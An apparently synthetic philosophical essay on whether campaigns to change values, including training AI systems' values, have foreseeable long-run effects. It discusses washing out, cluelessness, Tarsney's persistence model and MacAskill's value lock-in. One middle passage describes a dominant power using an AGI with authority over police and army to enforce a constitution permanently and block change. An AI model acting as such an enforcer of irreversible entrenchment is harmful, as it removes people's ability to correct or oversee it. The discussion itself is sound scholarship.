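# Can Anyone Tell Whether Efforts to Improve Future Values Will Do Good in the Long Run?

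## Value interventions and two doubts about their long-run effects

A value intervention is a deliberate effort to change which values people, institutions or AI systems hold, in order to affect the future. Values here are what someone cares about and will act to protect, such as equality, the honour of a nation or the welfare of animals. Such efforts are old, and some seem to have worked. In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Baumann names democracy, feminism and anti-racism as large changes in social values that came about at least partly through advocacy. There are two separate reasons to doubt that anyone can tell in advance whether such an effort will do good over thousands of years. The effects may fade to nothing, which philosophers call washing out, or they may last without anyone being able to tell whether they help or harm, which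 is called cluelessness.

The most familiar example is a campaign to increase concern for animals. Its organisers write, lobby and protest so that more people treat the suffering of farmed animals as a reason to act. Baumann describes two ways such a campaign could affect the far future. The new values might persist across generations, or they might revert after the campaign had already recruited people who, within their lifetimes, determined something lasting, such as the design of advanced AI.

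Teaching people to reflect on their values is a less partisan intervention, since the teacher sets out arguments for several positions and leaves the conclusion to the pupil. Baumann thinks most advocacy partly does something similar, by supplying arguments that move people towards what they would endorse on reflection, and partly just promotes the advocate's view. MacAskill (2025) also favours reflection in *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how to improve the future if humanity survives. He thinks we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like, so he would prefer a society that makes its major decisions reflectively to one that commits itself to a particular vision. Encouraging reflection still relies on the uncertain assumption that people who reflect will end up with better values than people who do not.

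The third example is choosing which values developers train an AI system to hold. MacAskill considers giving advanced AI good and reflective values a promising area of work, in addition to making it corrigible (willing to accept correction). In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay in the same series, he argues that most beings people create in the future will probably be AIs, and that their designers will be able to choose their preferences. Designers might pass on the same preferences without error, instead of having to persuade each new generation as campaigners do.

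MacAskill also uses arithmetic to argue that such work should rank alongside preventing catastrophe. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and that the future it then gets is worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would add 20 per cent of that 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best feasible future. Raising the quality of the surviving future to its maximum would add 72 per cent, 36 times as much. The figures are illustrative, though he says they are close to his own views. They cover how much could be gained but not the chance of success, and he regards tractability as the strongest argument against his position.

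### Why the long run may dominate

The far future could hold a very large number of people. In *The case for strong longtermism*, a philosophical paper, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. They start by estimating the future population from how long other species have lasted. If humanity lasts a million years, a plausible span for a mammal species, and ten billion people are born each century, then 10¹⁴ people are still to come. A million years may be too low an estimate. Tarsney notes in *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that a civilisation that never leaves Earth could survive for some 500 million years before the Sun makes the planet too hot for complex life.

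Space settlement or conscious digital minds would multiply the figure many times over. These possibilities are speculative, but the largest scenario to which one gives any real credence contributes most of the expected number. A 50 per cent chance that there will be no future people only halves that number, while a 1 per cent chance of a trillion lives a century for 100 million years multiplies it by 100. Greaves and MacAskill therefore think that any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10²⁴, and they repeat their calculations at 10¹⁴ for readers who give no credence to space settlement or digital minds.

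Small effects add up over so many lives. If a change in values made each of 10¹⁴ lives better by one millionth of the worth of a life, the total gain would equal the worth of 100 million lives. This calculation gives a future person's welfare the same weight as a present person's. Greaves and MacAskill grant that discounting welfare even modestly, simply because it comes later, would defeat their argument.

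The size of the future is a reason to campaign only if present efforts can affect it. Their effects may last, because parents pass values to their children and converts persuade others. Baumann suggests that the difference a campaign makes might even grow over time if the people it wins over become advocates themselves, but he does not claim to know whether it grows or shrinks on average.

### Expected value and sign

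Nobody can judge an action in advance by its actual results. Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, describes a doctor who, centuries ago, saved the life of a pregnant woman who turned out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, shows that the difficulty extends to trivial acts. Stopping to help someone across a road delays other travellers by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child does is then among the consequences of stopping. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will in fact have better consequences than another.

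The usual response is to compare expected values. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability the agent has reason to assign it when deciding. A 10 per cent chance of saving a million lives has an expected value of 100,000 lives, so it beats saving one life for certain, even though it will probably fail. The doctor chose well by this standard, whatever the outcome.

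The sign of an action is whether its total expected effect is positive or negative compared with some alternative, usually doing nothing. The comparison makes the sign a little easier to determine than it sounds because, as Greaves points out, one can ignore everything that would happen either way.

The values that a campaign tries to change are what people care about, whereas the "value" in "expected value" is how good an outcome is. Judging whether a value intervention has positive or negative expected value therefore requires a standard of goodness that does not simply follow whatever values win. MacAskill allows a moral realist, who believes in objective facts about value, to use the correct moral view, and an anti-realist to use the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection.

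### Separating the doubts

Washing out is the fading of an action's effects over time until they make no expected difference to the far future. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart compared remote consequences to the furthest ripples on a pond after a stone has dropped in. Greaves rejects this comparison as a description of actual effects, because changes in who is born multiply over the generations. The expected difference may well fade, however. Greaves and MacAskill likewise reject the claim that actual effects die away, but they take seriously the claim that expected differences between options shrink with time, perhaps so quickly that near-term effects matter most. They accept that this is true of some decisions. Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, models the trade-off with an altruist who receives signals about the future value of a near-term and a long-term project,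 in which the signals become noisier the further ahead they reach. If predictability falls fast enough, the near-term consequences should decide the choice.

A change in values can last without being a lasting effect of the campaign for it. Baumann gives the example of slavery, which may have ended because abolitionists argued against it or because industrialisation made slaves obsolete. If industrialisation would have ended it anyway, abolition is permanent, but in the long run the abolitionists only made it come sooner. MacAskill takes this into account in three conditions that an effect must meet to count against the claim that effects wash out. It must be path-dependent, meaning that it could easily not have occurred; it must last for a good fraction of the life of civilisation; and it must change, in a predictable direction, how good we expect the future to be. He calls the combination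 persistent path-dependence. Effects wash out when they do not persist or are not path-dependent, and we are clueless about them when we cannot predict whether they make the future better or worse.

Moving my hand might set off a chain of events that ends in a hurricane, but so might keeping it still, and I have no more reason to believe one than the other. Greaves argues that in such cases of simple cluelessness the two possibilities cancel in the calculation of expected value. The serious doubt concerns what she calls complex cluelessness, where there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. A campaign to change values is meant to have systematic effects, so its possible good and bad effects don't simply cancel. That intention can be read as a reason for optimism, as Greaves and MacAskill do for AI safety research, where they think it too pessimistic to insist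 that success is no more likely than the opposite. Baumann similarly holds that convincing more people of a value system seems good by that system's own standards, since they will go on to pursue it, though he adds that some considerations make this less robust than it looks.

Washing out and cluelessness are not sharply distinct, as Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge, because both concern what we can affect in expectation. The difference is clear enough in a numerical example.

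### One campaign in numbers

Suppose a campaign does 1 unit of good now. It also has a long-run effect of 1,000 units, which is good with probability *p* and bad with probability 1 − *p*. Its expected value is

1 + 1,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) = 1 + 1,000(2*p* − 1).

This comes to 101 at *p* = 0.55 and −99 at *p* = 0.45. Each percentage point of probability changes the total by 20 units, so a shift that few people could defend outweighs all the near-term good. The campaign breaks even at *p* = 0.4995, which means the one unit of foreseeable good moves the threshold by a twentieth of a percentage point.

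The size of the long-run effect need not be 1,000. The expected values for smaller effects are as follows.

| Size of the long-run effect | *p* = 0.55 | *p* = 0.50 | *p* = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 101 | 1 | −99 |
| 100 | 11 | 1 | −9 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the long-run effect washes out, the campaign moves down the table. At *p* = 0.45 the expected total becomes positive once the long-run effect falls below 10 units, and an effect smaller than 1 unit cannot make the total negative even if it is certain to be bad. The middle column covers simple cluelessness and any other case in which the chances of long-run good and harm are exactly equal. The expected total there is 1, however large the long-run effect.

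Someone who cannot say which column to use faces complex cluelessness. One way to represent this is with imprecise credences, which describe degrees of belief with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. If the set contains every *p* from 0.45 to 0.55, the expected value of the campaign ranges from −99 to 101, so it has no determinate sign. Choosing 0.50 because it lies in the middle would mean claiming that the reasons on the two sides balance exactly, which is more than the evidence shows.

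Chappell objects that reasons beyond our grasp cannot guide us, so we should go by the visible good of an action until a sceptic shows how to revise that estimate. In the example, that means keeping the 1 and setting the rest aside. This advice is easy to accept when we have no evidence about the long run, but harder when we have particular grounds to expect both backlash and progress, because the 1 is then by far the smallest quantity in the sum. Chappell concedes that it is less obvious that we may ignore a systematic effect whose direction we do not know.

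### How the doubts pull against each other

A critic cannot press both doubts at full strength against the same effect. If the effects of the animal campaign fade, its foreseeable benefits to animals determine whether it does good overall, and cluelessness about the year 10,000 doesn't matter. The campaign may then be well worth running, but there is no longer a reason to call it a value intervention, since it does good in the same way as a law on cage sizes. If the effects last, the near-term good hardly matters, and whether the campaign does good overall depends on *p*.

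An answer to one doubt can therefore make the other worse. MacAskill's reply to the objection that effects wash out relies partly on the prospect of value lock-in, an event after which powerful actors will very probably hold values only from a much narrower set than before. He takes the idea from Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, and thinks a lock-in could happen within our lifetimes, for instance if a dominant power used AI systems to enforce its constitution. A campaign that shifted values just before a lock-in would have a lasting effect, which would put it in the top row of the table, where an error about *p* matters most.

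Some people who accept that the effects of changing values wash out over time focus instead on preventing human extinction, because extinction is permanent. MacAskill replies that this choice still depends on judgments about values. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. He also thinks that if nothing from Earth settled our part of the cosmos, there is around a 50 per cent chance that aliens eventually would. Preventing extinction would then mostly change who is here, and whether that is an improvement depends on how good the replacements would be. His probabilities are guesses, but the quality of the replacements would still matter if the probabilities were quite different.

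The long-run effect can decide the campaign's sign even if it will probably fade. Suppose that a long-run effect of 1,000 units has only a 10 per cent chance of lasting and otherwise vanishes. The expected value is then 1 + 100(2*p* − 1), as in the second row of the table, and is still negative at *p* = 0.45. At that *p*, the campaign breaks even only if the chance of lasting falls to 1 per cent, or to 1 in 100,000 if the long-run effect is a million units. Evidence that most changes in values fade would therefore not be enough for the near-term good to decide the sign. The evidence would have to show that fading is close to certain, and the more there is at stake in the long run, the closer to certain it would have to be.

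## Mathematical models of whether a change in values lasts

The simplest model of fading uses one number, the chance each year that something erases the effect. If a campaign makes a country more concerned about animals, and this added concern has a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each year, the change lasts 100 years on average. Its chance of surviving *t* years is 0.99 to the power *t*, or about 37 per cent for a century and 1 in 23,000 for a millennium.

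As with the abolition of slavery, the campaign also stops making a difference once the change would have come anyway. Its effect therefore lasts only if the old values would have persisted without it, as Tarsney points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. The two rates add, so if the new values have a 0.6 per cent chance each year of disappearing, and the old ones would have had a 0.4 per cent chance each year of giving way, the campaign's effect fades at 1 per cent a year.

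The model can also include a 10 per cent chance that, 50 years after the campaign, whatever values then prevail become permanent. The concern for animals has a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, of surviving until then. On average, therefore, 0.61 × 0.10, or about 6 per cent, of the original effect lasts indefinitely. That is about 1,400 times what remains after 1,000 years of constant fading. If civilisation lasts a million years and the change is worth the same amount every year, the possibility of lock-in adds about 60,000 years' worth of benefit, compared with 100 in the model without it.

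The share of the effect that lasts indefinitely depends on when lock-in happens as well as how likely it is. The table shows this share for different lock-in dates, assuming a 10 per cent chance of lock-in in every case.

| Yearly chance of erasure before lock-in | Lock-in at year 50 | Lock-in at year 100 | Lock-in at year 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 9.0% | 6.1% |
| 1% | 6.1% | 3.7% | 0.07% |
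| 5% | 0.8% | 0.06% | practically nothing |

The timing of a campaign hardly matters if values fade slowly, but if they fade fast, the campaign has to come shortly before the lock-in to have much chance of a lasting effect. If the chance of lock-in were 1 per cent, every entry in the table would be a tenth as large.

Saying the values last "indefinitely" also assumes that nothing can erase them after the lock-in. Suppose there is still a 1 in 10,000 chance of erasure each year. The surviving 6 per cent then lasts 10,000 years on average, and the lock-in contributes about 600 years' worth of benefit, a hundredth of the earlier figure. The long-run rate of erasure therefore matters more than anything else in the calculation, and Tarsney built his model to study it.

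### Tarsney's race between growth and fading

An effect that fades can still matter if the amount at stake grows fast enough before the effect disappears. Tarsney compares two ways of giving away $1 million. Option *N* funds public health in poor countries, and option *L* funds work that makes human extinction less likely, such as research on engineered pandemics. He chose extinction because it is easy to quantify, but says the same model can describe attempts to improve institutions or moral values. Using estimates from the charity evaluator GiveWell, he assumes *N* produces 10,000 years of healthy life and counts that as one unit of value. *L* is the better choice if its expected value exceeds one unit.

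His far future begins 1,000 years from now, at *t* = 0. By then *L* has raised by a small amount *p* the probability that the world is in some target state, which in his example means that an intelligent civilisation exists. The difference lasts until what he calls an exogenous nullifying event. A negative one takes the world out of the target state whatever the philanthropist did, as a self-destructive war would. A positive one puts the world into that state anyway, for instance when another species builds a civilisation after humans have died out. Once either has happened, it no longer matters how the philanthropist spent the money. The expected value of *L* is

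EV(*L*) = *p* × ∫ [*v*ₑ + *v*ₛ · *n*((*t* − *t*ₗ)*s*)] · e⁻ʳᵗ d*t*,

where the integral runs from *t* = 0 until the universe can no longer support life. The term *v*ₑ is the yearly value, on Earth, of being in the target state, and *v*ₛ is the same for each settled star. Settlement begins at time *t*ₗ and spreads at speed *s*, and *n* gives the number of stars within the distance it has covered. The last factor, e⁻ʳᵗ, is the probability that no nullifying event has happened by time *t*, if such events occur at a rate of *r* per year. The number of stars grows with the cube of time, while e⁻ʳᵗ shrinks exponentially. Any positive *r* therefore wins in the end, and what matters is how much value accumulates first.

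Tarsney mostly chooses numbers that are unfavourable to *L*. For *p*, he supposes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for the next 1,000 years, the chance of surviving that period would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work out of the 10¹⁶ available, which makes *p* equal to 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He assumes 300 million people around each settled star and 6 billion on Earth, all with reasonably happy lives, and settlement that spreads at a tenth of the speed of light from the year 3022. He does not choose a value for *r*, but thinks it is below 1 per cent a year. These are his results, in units of the public health donation.

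| Nullifying events per year (*r*) | Value of *L* with space settlement | Value of *L* if humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 450 billion | 1.2 |

*L* beats *N* if nullifying events come less often than about once in 7,400 years with space settlement, or once in 83 million years without it. The Earthbound figure follows because the integral is then roughly *v*ₑ divided by *r*, and *p* times *v*ₑ is 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. That result depends heavily on his pessimism about the other inputs. If *p* is 10⁻¹⁰ and a future Earth supports a hundred times as much value as today's, *L* beats *N* as long as *r* is below 0.6 per cent a year.

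With settlement, reducing *r* from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ multiplies the value of *L* by 10,000, while a tenfold rise in *p* multiplies it by ten. On these assumptions, making a change more durable is worth far more than making it more likely.

### Why ignorance of the rate favours lasting effects

Nobody knows *r*, and this uncertainty strengthens the case for *L*. Suppose someone is 99.9 per cent sure that *r* is 1 per cent a year but gives a 0.1 per cent chance to a rate of one in a million. To find the chance that an effect lasts 10,000 years, they should average the probabilities of survival under the two rates. The fast rate gives e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero, and the slow rate gives 0.99, so the weighted average is about 0.001. Almost all of that comes from the hypothesis they thought very unlikely. If they averaged the rates instead, the chance would come out as effectively zero. An effect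 that has survived for 10,000 years is evidence that the rate is low.

Tarsney applies this by asking how little credence one could reasonably give to the hypotheses that favour *L*. He thinks it would be overconfident to give less than 1 in 1,000 to space settlement or, if settlement happens, less than 1 in 1,000 to a rate of one in a million or lower. Multiplying these gives a probability of one in a million, and that times 47 million is 47, so *L* already does far better than public health. If one also gives a 1 in 100 chance to settlement at 0.8 of the speed of light, and one in a million to computers around every star that simulate happy minds, the figure rises to 160 billion.

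Tarsney is uneasy about this result. The advantage of *L* could well depend on assumptions whose joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸ or less, and he does not claim to know whether expected value is a good guide at such odds. An anonymous reviewer told him that the chance of the simulated minds might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make that scenario's contribution to the sum negligible. Tarsney thinks this estimate is overconfident but grants that the evidence is inconclusive.

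### From survival to values

Tarsney concludes that the rate of nullifying events is probably higher for attempts to reform institutions or change social values than for preventing extinction, because such changes are easier to undo and easier to achieve later if we fail now. At one nullifying event per 1,000 years, the donation in the table is worth 0.00034 times as much as the public health programme. But the argument from uncertainty still applies. If someone thinks values will almost certainly keep changing but gives a small probability to their becoming very stable, most of a campaign's long-run expected value will come from the stable scenario, as in the example of a 10 per cent chance of lock-in.

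Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry object in a 2022 critique of the paper that Tarsney in effect assumes 1,000 years of persistence before he begins to model it. Strictly, *p* should include whatever the effect loses in that time. His estimate for extinction allows for this, since it estimates the chance of surviving the whole period. Nobody has an equivalent figure for a change in values, and the loss could be very large. A campaign whose effect shrank by 1 per cent a year would keep only 0.004 per cent of its initial effect by the year 3022.

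Friedman and colleagues add that an intervention's effect can fade without any event nullifying it. In their example, a man teaches a generation of leaders how to defuse nuclear crises, but the leaders retire and their successors have never had the lessons. Losing 1 per cent of an effect every year is equivalent in expected value to a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing all of it, so one could add this gradual loss to *r*. Tarsney discusses *r* in terms of wars, pathogens and new species, but for education or advocacy, ordinary forgetting might well be a larger part of *r* than these events.

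A change in values can also have a lasting expected effect even if no particular state lasts. Tarsney mentions that the quality of a society's values may follow an unbiased random walk, going up or down a step with equal probability in each period. A campaign that lifts it from 2 to 3 then raises its expected level by one step at every later date, even though the society may be at −5 a century later. If instead something pulls values back towards a baseline, the expected benefit shrinks by a constant fraction each period, as in the simple model. The two societies might look much the same for a few decades, so telling them apart would take long historical data series.

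### Two arguments that the long run rarely matters

The philosopher David Thorstad concludes that long-term benefits outweigh short-term ones only in special cases. Harris's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper *The scope of longtermism* gives three reasons. The effects of an action may fade quickly, which Thorstad calls "rapid diminution". They may persist but be impossible for us to predict, which he calls "washing out". People may also fail to recognise the options that are best for the long term even when they have them.

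An advocate of value interventions can accept most of this. Greaves and MacAskill already limit their claim to the most important decisions, and a campaign just before a lock-in would be a strong candidate for a special case. But Thorstad's argument shifts the burden of proof to the advocate. If most effects diminish rapidly, the advocate needs a specific reason to think that this one will not, and the size of the future is not one.

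Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, defends a stronger claim about a longer period, that we cannot justifiably believe anything we do now will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now. One of his arguments is that the universe may well be infinite, and that even a small credence in infinitely many good and bad consequences leaves the expected value of every action undefined. As he points out, we then could not rank donating to charity above burning down a neighbour's house. Ranking them requires a rule that leaves out the infinite part, such as ignoring everything after the last stars have burned out. Schwitzgebel regards that as a concession, because anyone who ignores the distant future on the grounds that we know too little about it may have to ignore nearer periods too.

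His argument about fading works even in a finite universe. For an action today to produce a trillion extra happy lives in a billion years, a causal chain has to hold for all that time. If the chain has a 50 per cent chance of breaking in each century, the chance that it holds for ten million centuries is less than 1 in 10 to the power of a million. He then assumes more generous numbers, starting with a 1 per cent chance that humanity, if it survives the next 10,000 years, nearly eliminates the risk of extinction and locks in good values. After that, he gives the chain only a 1 per cent chance of breaking per million years. The probability that it holds for a billion years is then 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, the same 0.00004 as before. Multiplying by the initial 1 per cent gives about 4 chances in 10 million, and this doesn't account for the chance that any particular donation contributed.

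Each of these figures uses a single rate, so the reply from uncertainty applies to them. Giving a 1 in 1,000 chance to a rate a thousand times lower than Schwitzgebel's generous one raises the probability that the chain holds for a billion years after the lock-in from 0.00004 to about 0.001. He could answer that even 1 in 1,000 is too much for such a stable world. I don't think we can settle that disagreement with arithmetic, since it is about how much credence to give a kind of society that has never existed.

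Schwitzgebel's conclusion also does not rule out effects that last for much less than a billion years. He accepts that some people or organisations might now do things whose consequences are still good or bad on balance in a thousand years. In Tarsney's model with *r* = 10⁻⁵, 99 per cent of the value of *L* arrives within the first million years of what Tarsney counts as the far future, a thousandth of the billion-year horizon that Schwitzgebel argues against.

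*Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022) quotes four objections that its author finds unpersuasive, including Schwitzgebel's argument in an earlier blog post that humanity cannot survive for a million years if it faces a 1 per cent risk of destruction in each century. If the risk stayed that high, the chance of survival would indeed be only about 2 in 10⁴⁴. But if it stayed at 1 per cent for a hundred centuries and then became negligible, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting the million years. Tarsney considers a decline in risk plausible but speculative, and cites Thorstad for the case against it. For changes in values, the corresponding question is whether the rate at which they are erased will eventually fall.

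### MacAskill's reasons to expect the rate to fall

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that the rate at which values and institutions change may fall soon. He compares their constant change throughout history to a spinning roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable until the ball settles in one slot. A future effect could meet his three conditions (being path-dependent, extremely persistent and predictable in its direction) even if no past effect has. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, to change the conditions under which values evolve. In August 2025 he cited the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045 on one definition.

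He takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in* by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. A feature of the world locks in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and is much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities that have a non-trivial probability. In value lock-in, that feature is the values of powerful actors, which afterwards very probably stay within a much smaller subset of the original possibilities.

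MacAskill admits that the definition has no sharp threshold. It also allows a civilisation's values to keep changing for ever within the subset, so the 6 per cent in the earlier calculation is an upper estimate. For example, if the subset contains both a civilisation that cares a great deal about animals and one that cares only a little, the effect of a campaign that moved opinion between the two can still fade after the lock-in.

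Some of his mechanisms give people more control over what comes after them. In the most detailed one, a dominant power would write a constitution, train an AGI to understand it and aim to enforce it, and give that AGI authority over the police and the army. The dominant power would store copies of the AGI in many places and reload the original from time to time to check whether later versions had drifted. Without a dominant power, two countries could bind each other by treaty in much the same way, if each could inspect the other's AI systems.

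Death has always limited how long one set of rulers and their values can last. Digital minds would not age, and medicine might stop people from ageing too. MacAskill imagines Stalin, in the 1950s, copying his mind into a computer and staffing the politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. Rulers who die could get a similar result by choosing the preferences of the AI systems, and perhaps the children, who succeed them. They would hardly need surveillance, because the population would sincerely support them. MacAskill notes that this could happen even without a dictator. If moral progress depends partly on new generations who grow up without their elders' convictions, any society that designs its successors to agree with it might lose that source of progress.

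People might also modify themselves. A believer could choose to become so certain of a religion that no evidence would change their mind, or a party member could make their loyalty irrevocable. Some changes would be self-reinforcing, such as a wish to obey a teacher that includes a wish to keep that wish. Such modifications matter for the long run only if the people who make them keep power for a very long time.

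The remaining mechanisms reduce disruption from outside. New technologies have often upset established powers, but a civilisation at technological maturity, having discovered nearly everything it ever will, would have no more such upheavals. Its AI systems could also foresee most floods and epidemics. Competition between states would end if one became dominant, or weaken considerably if defence became far easier than attack. MacAskill thinks that distant star systems might be easy to defend. Whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely, and how people initially divided them would shape everything afterwards.

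Each mechanism removes one cause of erasure, and the total rate of erasure cannot fall below the rate from the causes that remain. Immortal rulers can still lose a war, and a dominant state whose citizens are designed to be loyal can still have a constitution that nobody knows how to apply to new circumstances. The mechanisms therefore have to work together. MacAskill thinks they might, since an explosion in AI capability could produce many of them within years or decades.

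### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime would not need to have all of this in place from the start. MacAskill describes leaders who can very probably hold power for 10 years, and who use that time to make it very probable that they will hold it for another 20, and then for 40. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. Suppose the terms keep doubling and each carries a 5 per cent chance of failure. The probability of surviving 27 terms, which add up to more than a billion years, is 0.95²⁷, or about 25 per cent. If every term lasted 10 years, the chance of surviving even 1,000 years would be below 1 per cent.

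Schwitzgebel's causal chain and MacAskill's regime therefore differ in how the rate of failure changes. Survival over a billion years is practically impossible if the rate is constant, but only unlikely if each success makes the next period proportionally safer. MacAskill supports the second possibility by pointing to the many rulers who have tried to entrench themselves, and to the American founders, whose constitution has preserved some of their values for about 250 years. But no ruler has yet had the means to keep making each term longer than the last indefinitely.

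MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values of the future are spread around their average. His estimate means that about a third of the variance depends on how events this century turn out, and the rest on what comes later. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, would fall by only about 18 per cent. The estimate doesn't measure how much of the fall anyone can influence, since a war that nobody can prevent might cause much of it.

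The economist Robin Hanson thinks lock-in on this scale is implausible. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post about an earlier version of the argument, he says it needs a power with stable values to take over and impose its will everywhere for ever. He thinks the only one of MacAskill's scenarios that could achieve this is a sudden takeover by a single AI system that rapidly improves itself, and he is sceptical of it. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

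The treaties and defensible star systems in the later essay partly answer this objection because they don't require a single ruler. But they replace the assumption of a takeover with another strong one, that rivals can verify each other's AI systems or that attack will always be difficult. The objection about aliens is weaker. A billion years is far longer than any campaigner needs an effect to last, and the effect could still influence what the aliens found here.

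Schwitzgebel thinks a system of government too rigid to change might make extinction more likely because it could not respond to unforeseen problems. He also doubts that we could bind future generations to our values for ever if they have the creativity and intelligence that longtermists presumably want to preserve. MacAskill's designed beings are a reply to this, since designers might be able to produce successors who never question the values they received. But an advocate of reflection would have little reason to count that as a success.

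### Which numbers anyone has measured

The inputs that can be estimated fairly well hardly affect the conclusions. Astronomers can count stars, and GiveWell bases its estimate of the cost of saving a life on studies of existing programmes. Tarsney's figure for humanity's working hours is rough, but it is very unlikely to be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

The rate *r* affects the results most, and Tarsney says he cannot estimate it. One component of *r* is the rate at which other civilisations appear, and he cites an analysis by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord in which plausible values for that rate span more than 200 orders of magnitude. The one percentage point behind *p* is a judgment about what a thousand years of total effort could achieve. Tarsney acknowledges that his minimum credences are also judgments, and MacAskill presents his figure of one third as his own view, without a calculation.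 The 1 per cent yearly rate, the 10 per cent chance of lock-in and the date of year 50 are only illustrations.

There is at least some evidence about how values fade, because researchers have followed up on some past attempts to change them. They can't do the same for lock-in, which has never happened on a global scale.

### What permanence does to a mistake

None of these calculations determines whether a change is good or bad. Longer persistence multiplies the change's expected value, even if that value is negative. The factor of 0.06 applies equally to a campaign that spreads a correct idea of what is good for animals and to one that spreads a mistaken idea. Tarsney assumes that the target state is better in expectation than its alternative. MacAskill similarly requires that persistent path-dependence predictably change the value of the future, but the mechanisms he describes would preserve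 a bad constitution just as effectively as a good one.

Tarsney raises the worry that a state can persist without remaining good, and finds it more compelling than the suggestion that *p* is even smaller than he assumes. If civilisations wander between good and bad institutions or moral norms, ensuring that a civilisation exists might have an expected value close to zero. He doubts that it would be quite that close, because the good and the bad would have to balance almost exactly. If they don't, the total can be positive or negative.

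Friedman and colleagues found a related gap in his treatment of uncertainty. When he gives a small probability to stars full of simulated happy minds, he assumes that the remaining possibilities are not negative on average. They point out that settlers might take factory farming with them, or that the simulated minds might suffer. The worst case is as bad as the best case is good, at about 10¹⁶ times the value of an ordinary settled star, so even a minute chance of it makes the average of the remaining possibilities negative. They do not think this overturns his conclusion, since the best outcomes may still outweigh the worst. But the balance between the best and worst outcomes determines whether a campaign to change values does good or harm.

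Fading also gives people time to correct mistakes. Suppose a campaign is equally likely to do good or harm, and that good changes disappear at 1 per cent a year but harmful ones at 2 per cent, because people notice the harm and reverse them. The good change then lasts 100 years on average and the harmful one 50, so the campaign has a positive expected value. An immediate lock-in would remove this advantage by making both kinds of change permanent. A lock-in after 50 years would preserve 61 per cent of the good changes and 36 per cent of the harmful ones.

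The opposite pattern is also possible. MacAskill expects that people who become global dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and such people would work hard to stop anyone from reversing what they had done. If harmful changes are reversed less often than good ones, they will make up a larger share of the surviving changes the longer a civilisation waits before its values lock in.

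## Experiments and historical data on how long changed values last

The models depend on how fast changed values fade, and experiments can estimate this for the first weeks or months. Researchers try to persuade some people chosen at random, leave others alone, and question both groups again later. Few such experiments follow people for more than a year. For longer periods, economists look for traces of old events in the values of people living today. Their data cover centuries but give much weaker evidence of cause and effect.

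### Changing minds by conversation

In December 2014 Miami-Dade County banned discrimination against transgender people, and campaigners who feared a backlash sent 56 canvassers to voters' doors. In conversations of about ten minutes, the canvassers asked voters to remember a time when others had judged them for being different, and to use that memory to imagine what transgender people go through. This method, called deep canvassing, gets the voter to do much of the thinking. Researchers randomly assigned voters to this conversation or one about recycling. They then gave the 501 voters who came to the door four surveys over three months, presented as an unrelated opinion poll.

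The conversations raised voters' warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a survey scale, compared with a rise of 8.5 points in Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. The difference between the groups appeared in all four surveys. Six weeks after the conversations, once the survey defined the word "transgender", voters who had taken part also supported the new law more than the others did, by 0.36 points on a scale from −3 to +3. The gap remained after a hostile television advertisement, and at three months it was 0.30. The remaining sample of 385 people was too small to show whether the gap had begun to shrink.

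The effects of deep canvassing have lasted less well on a more familiar subject. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025) tested it on attitudes to jails and policing, and half of the persuasive conversations discussed racism explicitly. One week later, both versions had raised support for putting fewer people in jail. The effect held up poorly after voters heard the opposing case, and again after six months. Many people in Miami may not have known what "transgender" meant, whereas most Americans have heard arguments about crime all their lives. New values may last longer when people have few old ones to return to, but two experiments are not enough to establish that.

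Canvassers can also move voters toward the opposite view. Panagopoulos, Krasno and colleagues (2026), in *Pounding the Pavement*, report that arguments against campaign finance reform may have strengthened support for it. They found clearer evidence that voters who heard arguments against their own view came to think the issue more important, both soon afterwards and in the longer term. If that is the effect that lasts, a campaign may leave the public caring more about the issue but agreeing no more with the campaigners.

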